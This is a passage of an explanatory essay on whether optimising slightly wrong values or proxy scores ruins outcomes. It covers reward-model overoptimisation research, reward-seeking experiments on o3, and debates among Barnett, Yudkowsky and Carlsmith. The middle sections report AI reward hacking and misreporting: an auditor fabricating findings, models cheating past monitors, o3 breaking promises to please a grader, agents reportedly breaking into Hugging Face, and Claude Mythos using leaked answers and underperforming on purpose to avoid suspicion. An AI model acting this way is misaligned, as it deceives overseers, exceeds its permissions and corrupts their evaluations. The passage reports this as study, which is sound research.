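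*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a correlation breaking in this way. A language model has three possible answers to a question. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which answer C scores extremely well.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
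| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Someone who checked a few typical answers would mostly see A and B, and find that the proxy ranked them correctly. Taking one answer at random gives an average quality of 0.74. Keeping the highest-scoring answer out of five raises this to 0.84, but keeping the highest out of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because a sample that large probably includes C. An exhaustive search always returns C, with a quality of 0.40, which is much worse than not optimising at all.

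For the argument to work in a real case, somebody has to show that an option like C exists, that the search can reach it and that its true value is low. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight and writes that its defenders would need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

It is also doubtful that a broken correlation makes the chosen option no better than a random one. A slightly wrong utility function is right about most things, and the world that maximises it will still contain whatever the function requires. If it requires conscious, healthy people with close friends and is wrong only about how much variety they want, that world will contain such people and look nothing like random matter. The theorem about heavy tails does imply that the result is no better than average, but it assumes large independent errors, and nobody has shown that errors in a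 description of human values are like that.

A different line of research asks whether any imperfect proxy is safe to improve on. A proxy is "hackable" if some change of policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) raises the proxy's score while lowering the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems on this by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, one of them with a correction:

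- If the agent can adjust its policy in every direction by arbitrarily small amounts, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all its policies exactly as the target does, and useless ones that give every policy the same score.
- If the agent has only a finite list of policies then, under a mild condition, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the target and isn't useless.

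Whether a proxy is hackable therefore provably depends on how widely the optimiser searches. But a proxy can be hackable without being very dangerous. Hackability requires only that at least one step that improves the proxy makes the true objective worse, and the loss might be very small.

### Goods that the proxy leaves out

The harm from omitting something entirely is easier to work out. Suppose an agent has four units of a resource to divide among four goods, such as health, friendship, knowledge and freedom, and its proxy counts only the first three. The agent gives 4/3 units to each of those three and none to freedom.

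If true value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, the best division is one unit each, which scores 4. The proxy's choice scores 3 × √(4/3), or about 3.46, a loss of 13%. If true value is the product of the four amounts, the best division scores 1 and the proxy's choice scores 0.

The agent makes the same mistake and divides the resource the same way in both cases. The loss differs because more of one good can make up for the lack of another under the square-root rule but not under the product rule. If the proxy counts *m* of *n* goods, the agent still achieves √(*m*/*n*) of the best possible value under the square-root rule, so omitting 10 goods out of 100 would lose only about 5%.

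Under the product rule, all value is lost only if the omitted good can fall to zero. If a tenth of a unit of it survived as a by-product, the other three goods would get 1.3 units each and the product would be about 0.22, which is a severe loss but not a total one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has several attributes, and a human's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A robot indefinitely optimises a proxy for the human's utility that includes only some of the attributes.

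Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and get a better score. They point out that this isn't necessarily a bad result. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited evaluation must under-invest in the qualities the evaluation omits, though this under-investment may also be mild or ruinous.

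The second theorem gives conditions under which the result must be bad. Roughly, if moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if costs and benefits add up separately across attributes and every attribute has diminishing returns that shrink towards zero.

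The size of the loss depends heavily on the proviso about how far an attribute can fall. Suppose each good contributes 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is its amount, and the amounts still can't add up to more than four. This rule satisfies the conditions of the theorem. The best division scores 2.53. If the forgotten good can't go below zero, optimising the proxy scores 2.21, again a loss of 13%. If it can fall to −2, as debt or pollution might, the agent pushes it that low and uses the freed resources to give the other goods two units each, and the total falls to −3.8. With a minimum of −5, the total is about −145.

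Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content online. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Their squares can add up to at most 100. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. Utility is then about 14 out of a possible 20. This is a serious failure, and worse than a balanced starting point, but users still have most of the achievable value. The more dramatic version of the theorem applies to attributes that can get worse without limit.

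The model also yields two remedies. If the robot can hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy, each time including the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Provided the robot doesn't waste resources, each small step then improves the world. Combining both methods eventually leads to the best possible state. But the robot mustn't change the world faster than people can respond, or prevent them from changing its objective. Grace's argument that imperfect AI may be tolerable rests on similar conditions. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain on its proxy, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once.

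### Worse than the best, or worse than today?

The damage from optimising a slightly wrong objective depends on whether more of one good can make up for the loss of another, how likely the proxy is to be very wrong, how its errors relate to true value, and how far the optimiser searches. It also depends on what the outcome is compared with, since a future could lose most of the value of the best possible one and still be better than the present.

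Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, try to distinguish catastrophic performance from performance that is merely bad. Their "baseline value" is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Their "orthogonal value" is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further an agent takes the world from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic its performance. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline but doesn't cause a catastrophe. They interpret the degree of catastrophe as the extent to which the agent undoes the benefits of past human activity and of other conditions that suit people, such as a breathable atmosphere.

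In the example of the four goods, suppose people had a quarter of a unit of each before anyone deployed the agent. Under the square-root rule, the world was worth 2, so the agent's 3.46 is a large improvement even though it has eliminated freedom. Under the product rule, the world was worth about 0.004, and eliminating freedom has reduced that to zero. If a theorem only compares an agent's result with the best possible one, we can't use it to tell this kind of improvement from a disaster.

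*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argues that disaster is the normal result for sufficiently capable agents. It considers an AI with a fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the AI brings them about. In the cases it covers, almost all possible outcomes have a value near zero, the present is well above that, and an agent that brilliantly pursued an unrelated objective would end up near zero. Incompetent agents are fairly safe in this setting. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network will probably fall over. The paper proves that, under its conditions, a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe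 and produces a valuable outcome.

A simplified calculation illustrates why the amount of information in an objective matters. Suppose that only one outcome in 2^1000 is good, and that an agent can identify the good ones only from its objective. If the objective carries 100 bits of information about human preferences, the agent has at most about a 10% chance of picking a good outcome, however cleverly it searches. The objective would need nearly 1,000 bits for the agent to pick a good outcome reliably.

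The theorem covers objectives that an AI learns from human choices as well as ones a programmer writes by hand. But learning can supply far more information than a programmer could. The amount needed depends on how complex human preferences are and how rare good outcomes are. The argument is also much weaker for an agent that can reach only outcomes resembling the present, because a far larger share of those are good, so finding a good one takes less information.

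## What have AI systems shown so far?

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether value is fragile, which would mean letting a powerful agent optimise a whole future for slightly wrong values and then seeing what that future was worth. Experiments on existing AI systems address two narrower questions. One is how soon optimising a model for an imperfect score stops bringing it closer to what its developers wanted. The other is whether models have learned human values well enough to supply the description that Yudkowsky thought so hard to write. A model could judge outcomes accurately and still act to maximise a score, so accurate judgements are no evidence that it will act on them.

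### Optimising a learned score

Developers often use a reward model to improve a language model's answers. The reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the scores it gives new answers are a proxy for what people prefer. Developers can have the language model generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score ("best-of-*n*"), or they can use reinforcement learning (RL) to change the language model itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

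To find out how far such a proxy can be trusted, researchers need a great many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by having a large reward model play the part of the humans:

1. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
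2. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy, using best-of-*n* in some runs and RL in others.
4. They scored the results with the gold model, which the optimisation had never consulted.

The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, so that *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model. The gain in gold score is then

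- *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and
- *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for RL,

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it began at twice that distance. With RL, it peaks at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1) and is back where it began at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the formula can be turned into numbers of answers. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, it gives:

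| Answers generated | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising, as it does for the employer who tests applicants. Gao and colleagues think it fell mostly because of an extremal effect. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anybody wants. The team had seen this happen in other experiments.

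Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the optimised model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the point at which the gold score peaked. That is mildly reassuring, since the larger model's score might have peaked much sooner. But the researchers tested only two sizes and doubted that either model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

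Taken literally, both formulas predict an unlimited loss as *d* grows, but the experiments stopped far short of that. A loss here means only a worse answer to someone's request. The gold model was correct by definition, so the experiments left out any gap between what human raters choose and what they really want.

The same problem occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the RL curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

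Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the limit on KL divergence and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, nobody can gain more than

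*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

More search helps only up to a point, after which the data are no longer enough to tell the best answers apart. If *p* is 1% and there are 600 comparisons, more search stops helping once *n* reaches about 35, and the maximum gain is about 2.3 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops helping at an *n* of about 16,000, and the maximum gain is about 4.2 standard deviations. So with 500 times as much data, the useful search is nearly 500 times as wide, but the maximum gain slightly less than doubles.

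They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and kept the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log *M*) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M*. A curve in log *M* fit almost exactly as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern held when noise changed about a third of the labels. The theorem assumes that quality is normally distributed, so it doesn't cover rare, disastrously bad answers.

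### Score-chasing outside controlled experiments

The researchers in these studies set out to over-optimise, but over-optimisation also happens to people who are trying to avoid it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for finding worrying behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. When they rewarded it for correctly naming a behaviour they had planted, it learned to state conclusions it had not established.

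The researchers got better results when they used a judge that compared two investigations of the same target and added some targets with nothing hidden to find. The trained auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. So a better proxy fixed the problem at this level of optimisation, as the mathematics of proxies suggests it can.

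Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects is an obvious alternative, but the penalty becomes part of the score, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They propose confining whatever the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then deleting those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

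Hu and colleagues also note that recent frontier models still cheat at their tasks and that some of this cheating has caused real-world incidents. They cite a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation during which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hu and colleagues attribute the break-in to cheating for a score. If they are right, it roughly fits the pattern Yudkowsky described, in which a capable agent works hard on a narrow objective and does harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI could still investigate and publish a technical report afterwards, as Yudkowsky's critics would expect while no AI system is in overall control.

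### Doing what the grader rewards

A model can cheat without any idea that something is grading it. It may have learned a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a more general tendency, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. (The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs.)

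One of their examples involves a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Such cases are suggestive, but researchers can't rely on a model to reveal its reasons, and a capable model may recognise an artificial conflict as a test. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model also behaves exactly like one that shares their aims. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed:

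1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how differently they behaved.

The two parties' preferences must conflict, because a model that reads only that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and switched to that style.

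The researchers began with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested several versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, averages the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The models' tendency to side with the grader against users or developers grew during training, though by different amounts on different tasks. There was much less change when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader.

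They then made the choice a moral one. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found it could finish the task only by using it. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

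The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before reading any documents. The 9% is therefore more informative, because it suggests that the late version could keep its word and did so mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Both rates may be too low, since the documents discuss honesty a great deal and may have made both copies more honest. Comparing the copies removes much of that effect, and the gap between them grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

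To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please developers and one to please the grader. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second cheating model shifted much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had adopted cheating less fully.

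It is unclear how widely this applies. Users never interact with a version of o3 without safety training, and the researchers can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the blogger vigji, describes an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. The effect didn't appear. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that RL does not always produce reward-seeking.

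Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow because pleasing the grader works on every task, while most tricks work on only one kind. As an invented example, suppose a trick suited to one task starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and each round of training on a task multiplies the frequency of whatever works there by 1.2. After 100 rounds on that one task, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly among ten tasks, each with its own trick, every trick grows for only ten rounds while reward-seeking grows for all 100. Reward-seeking then ends up about 1,300 times as common as any of the tricks.

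*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, uses a toy model to reach the same hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking becomes dominant given enough variety, however rare it is at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure such effects. Their framework, "trait selection decomposition", quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several RL pipelines and models. If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, then the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, training it on a wider range of cases, could make reward-seeking more likely.

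RL can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's results on several other tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results on a small open model, but got much weaker ones on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Better test scores can't show whether such a model has become more honest or has merely learned that graders like honesty, though a method like that of Højmark and colleagues might.

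The promise-breaking test forces a single choice between two goals. The fragility argument is more concerned with an agent that must balance many goods over a long time and could come to neglect some of them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues study a related problem in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They note that when an agent works unsupervised for long periods, even a well-specified goal may shift so gradually that the agent's behaviour changes only subtly. A model might therefore pass every single-choice test and still, over thousands of steps, come to neglect its other goals in favour of one.

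### Did GPT-4 solve the problem of describing human values?

Yudkowsky's rescue wish fails because the owner of the Outcome Pump can't write down everything that matters about saving a person. Modern language models seem to manage this quite easily. If asked whether an explosion that threw someone's mother out of a building would be a good rescue, they will answer no.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this should change some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. His argument depends on a distinction between three achievements:

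- *Understanding*: an AI can predict what people value, though it might lie about it or say nothing.
- *Specification*: people have a function they can actually use, which takes any outcome and reliably tells them how good it is.
- *Caring*: an AI acts to bring about what the function rates highly.

Barnett's claim is about specifying human values. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions, and it generally did what users meant even when they had said something slightly different. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He agrees that MIRI never expected understanding human values to be the obstacle, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

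MIRI's researchers had suggested that this would be difficult. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. The first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail in that way.

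Barnett thinks that requiring better judgement than an ordinary person's raises the standard after the fact. Yudkowsky's essay about the rescue describes the task as capturing "all the judgments you would make", which are the judgements of one ordinary human brain.

As Barnett summarises it, MIRI replies that the argument was always that a superintelligence would know what people value but not care about it. Soares has written that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than choosing the goal.

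Barnett answers that MIRI had presented both parts as hard. He also thinks that solving specification makes caring easier to achieve, because developers with a usable function only have to make an AI care about the function's output, which is simple to refer to even though the function is complex. Otherwise, they have to make the AI care about something enormously complicated.

Yudkowsky disputed this in 2024. He argued that nobody can attach a function to an AI's goals directly, because the function has to exist as some physical thing. If that thing is a person pressing a button to approve, a capable AI might find that the most reliable way to get approval is to drug the person or seize the button. Barnett is more optimistic that supervisors can stay in control. He thinks checking work is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use simpler AI tools to help them check.

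The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Barnett's forecast about specification has held up well, since the worrying cases seldom involve a model that misunderstood what people wanted. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model could anticipate how people would react to its cheating, so the problem wasn't that it misunderstood what they wanted.

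But the same cases support MIRI's point about caring. The late version of o3 often acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers wanted honesty, but broke its promise anyway. It had learned to care, in whatever sense a model does, more about the grader's verdict than about what the verdict was supposed to measure. This is a mild form of the problem with Yudkowsky's button. A more accurate grader wouldn't necessarily fix it, because such a model has no reason to behave well when nothing is grading it.

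If the whole difficulty is getting an AI to care, though, complexity of value matters less than Yudkowsky's original argument suggested. A participant in the later debate on LessWrong supported this with a calculation. An AI whose goals are set at random has about a 1 in 2^*N* chance of ending up with a particular goal that takes *N* bits to specify. Even for a fairly simple goal of 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰, so the AI would almost certainly miss it unless its developers could steer the AI. If they can, complexity may not be much of an obstacle, because neural networks now routinely learn very complex functions.

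### A good judge under strong optimisation

Another reply to Barnett is that models do judge well, but that this doesn't solve specification. GPT-4 learned from human feedback, so its moral answers are, in effect, predictions of what human raters would approve of on brief reflection. These predictions work well for the questions people usually ask. But an optimiser would search for the judge's mistakes, which was also the concern in the early reply to Grace. The harder it searches, the more accurate the judge has to be.

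The experiments on learned scores support this reply. Each of Gao and colleagues' proxies was a judge trained on thousands of examples, and picking the best of many ordinary answers was enough to expose its errors. Language models used as judges have the same problem. According to Hu and colleagues, models trained against such a judge have learned to cheat too subtly for it to detect, and even to impersonate it.

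An ordinary person's judgement is not safe from optimisation either. In an early OpenAI experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback to grasp a ball learned instead to make it look to the human raters as if it had. The system was weak by current standards, but it still found an error in human judgement. This counts against Barnett's view that a judge as good as an ordinary person would be an adequate specification, at least if a system is optimised hard against that judge.

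A learned judge can also improve with more data. If the amount of safe search grows roughly in proportion to the data, as Aouad and colleagues' formula implies, developers who want to search a thousand times more widely need about a thousand times as many comparisons. That may be feasible for an AI that chooses among ordinary plans, particularly if people keep correcting the judge's mistakes. But no amount of human feedback could cover the options of an agent that searches through every way of arranging a galaxy. A learned judge of about human quality could therefore be enough for the AI systems Grace had in mind, which gain influence slowly and remain open to correction, but it would fall far short for the one Yudkowsky feared.

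## Does the argument condemn other people's values too?

If ordinary human judgement is not a safe guide for an AI that can rearrange galaxies, a human with the same power might not be safe either. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith points out that the argument from extreme optimisation applies to any two sets of values, including those of two people, and everybody's values differ at least a little. So unless there is something special about humans, the argument implies that most people, given that much power, would be roughly as bad by one another's values as a paperclip maximiser would be.

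Carlsmith was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who accuses people worried about AI of treating AIs as alien and of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. In Carlsmith's account, Yudkowsky would not trust AIs with complete power over the future because their values are too different from ours, and Hanson replies that the same is true of the humans who will exist by default. One LessWrong reader argued for taking this seriously, since genetic engineering of moral instincts or AIs with superhuman powers of persuasion could make far-future human values very alien to people alive today. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible, but he thinks the fragility argument makes the discomfort behind it worse.

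The essay's title refers to an earlier essay in the same series, *Deep atheism and AI risk*, in which Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence. He finds this mistrust in Yudkowsky's writings, but Yudkowsky still trusts human hearts, which a deeper atheist would not.

### Two kinds of utilitarian

Carlsmith's best example is a pair of moral theories. Negative utilitarians differ from classical ones in wanting only the least suffering, whatever happens to pleasure. Followers of the two theories have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, and even read the same blogs. They also agree about a great deal in practice. With some invented numbers, it is easy to see where they stop agreeing:

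| Future | Pleasure | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world today | 100 | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| Today, with one painful disease cured | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| As much bliss as possible | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | −1,000 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classical utilitarian and the negative utilitarian both want to cure the disease, and equally strongly. But with complete control of the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and accept some suffering to do so, while the negative utilitarian would empty it of life.

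One person's ideal future can be a disaster for another without the reverse being true. The classical utilitarian loses everything in the empty universe, while the negative utilitarian objects to the blissful one only because of the suffering in it, and would rate it equal to the empty one if it contained none. In a follow-up essay of August 2024, Carlsmith notes that the usual worries about fragility hardly apply to people who mainly want to prevent something, since they are comparatively content with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

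Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander to explain why similar moralities separate in this way. Alexander compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes. After that, the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories agree about theft and charity because people designed them to fit the same familiar cases, but they give very different answers in cases far outside ordinary life, which nobody designed them to fit.

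Yudkowsky's own thought experiments raise the same difficulty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of the endlessly repeated experience or the happy delusion. If they still approved after reflection, they would be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

Some of the standard reasons for expecting AIs to end up with strange values also seem to apply to humans. Nate Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of interconnected parts, whose eventual goals depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds are also rather messy, and that people also resolve their conflicts in ways that depend on the details. Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" against a false belief but not against an odd goal, so a mind reflecting on its goals could settle in many different places, but that would be just as true of a person. AIs do start further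 from us than other humans do, but the argument contains no estimate of how close would be enough.

### Only me, and only now

Someone who fully accepted this argument would conclude that the future can be good only if they control it. Even that might not be enough, because a book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion could slightly change their values for no good reason. By the same argument, the changed person would be no better than a paperclip maximiser, so they could not trust even their own future self with control.

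Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He offers it as a warning about where four assumptions lead if nobody qualifies them: that clever agents seek power, that someone will optimise the future intensely, that value is fragile, and that moral reflection has nothing to anchor it. He thinks plenty of humans, even as all-powerful rulers, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and probably one that is nice to live in.

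The reasoning may fail even before its last step. Another LessWrong reader distrusted even their present self, because power corrupts and because they knew how to make moral progress only by talking with people of roughly equal power. If that is right, a solitary dictator would be a bad choice by the dictator's own standards.

The absurd conclusion is a reason to doubt the original argument. If small differences between people's values would not ruin the future, there must be a reason, and it might also apply to some AIs. Carlsmith hopes the human case will provide clues about how much slightly wrong values matter in general.

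### Three claims behind the conclusion

In the August essay, Carlsmith separates several claims that are easy to run together. The bleak view of other people needs three of them:

- *Fragility*: if two agents have slightly different values on reflection (the values each would endorse after ideal information and thought), a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's.
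- *Non-convergence*: two agents whose desires and convictions differ slightly today will still differ at least somewhat after reflection.
- *Extreme optimisation*: sophisticated agents with mature technology will actually optimise as intensely as the fragility claim supposes.

The argument needs all three claims. If value isn't fragile, people with different ideals could still enjoy one another's futures. If a wide range of people would arrive at the same values, it wouldn't matter that some neighbouring set of values was ruinous. If nobody optimises to the extreme, other people's perfect worlds might be horrifying, but nobody would build them. Someone who thinks each claim is 60% likely, and independent of the others, should think there is only about a 22% chance that all three are true.

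Carlsmith thinks non-convergence is probably false for small variations on a single person. He also would not be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own standards. He describes these as guesses.

A reader of the August essay pointed out that fragility definitely fails under at least one condition. Suppose Anna and Ben each score every possible future from 0 to 100, and their scores never differ by more than 5.

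1. Let Ben's favourite future score *b* for Ben. It then scores at least *b* − 5 for Anna.
2. Anna's own favourite scores at least as high for her, so at least *b* − 5.
3. That future therefore scores at least *b* − 10 for Ben.

Ben loses at most 10 points, however hard Anna optimises. A small difference in values can ruin the future only if it is small in familiar cases and large somewhere else, as with the train lines. This makes the question more precise but no easier to answer, because nobody has much idea how far two people's considered views differ on how galaxies should be arranged.

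How much optimisation the disaster requires also matters. Humans and paperclip maximisers have such different values that even half-hearted pursuit of what one wants produces little that the other wants. Carlsmith suggests considering a smaller difference, in which an AI tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of each. It is much less clear how powerful such an AI would have to be before its behaviour departed radically from what people wanted.

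### Would people agree after enough thought?

People on Yudkowsky's side have often been asked "aligned with whom?", and Carlsmith says the question usually frustrates them, because they have just warned that everyone is about to die and the listener wants to argue about which humans should be in charge. Carlsmith has some sympathy, since if unaligned AI will kill everybody, that argument is pointless and might start a race. But this reply assumes that the case about AI is sound, which Hanson disputes.

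A more philosophical reply is that humans have enough in common to argue about morality. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) addresses an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. If "wrong" means only "forbidden by my own norms", then Bob, who calls abortion wrong, and Sally, who denies it, are not disagreeing, since each could be right about their own norms. Yudkowsky accepts something like this for a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser, but thinks it would be extreme to believe it about a fellow human. In his view, even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if the psychopath, fully informed, would choose to take a pill that cured them.

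This is a reason to keep arguing with people, but not much evidence that the arguments would end in agreement. Yudkowsky grants that some psychopaths might refuse the pill, and his readers disagree about how much convergence he expects. One, who had recently read his whole series of posts on metaethics, thought the series made sense only if differences between human brains hardly affect people's values on reflection, except perhaps in psychopaths. Another remembered a weaker claim, that human reflection leads to a fairly small region among all possible goals. The weaker claim isn't enough to answer Carlsmith because, as the second reader put it, a psychopath probably wouldn't end up wanting paperclips, but other people might be unhappy in the psychopath's ideal world, or not exist in it.

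Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should do allows for some disagreement. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Arbital's reference page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains that the AI would follow these wishes only as far as most existing humans would want the same things. Nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips, for example, and still disagree about much else. A later post, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, quotes the further safeguard that it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", so strong opposition from some people would count for more than mild support from others.

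Such an AI would not impose one person's perfect world on everybody else. How much it would do depends on how far people's wishes agree, and further thought may not bring them closer. The post *CEV* argues that coherence gets harder to reach the more one extrapolates people's wishes. People who agree today because they face the same practical constraints might want different things once they could imagine and have almost anything. One response was to find out what humanity agrees on now and extrapolate only from that.

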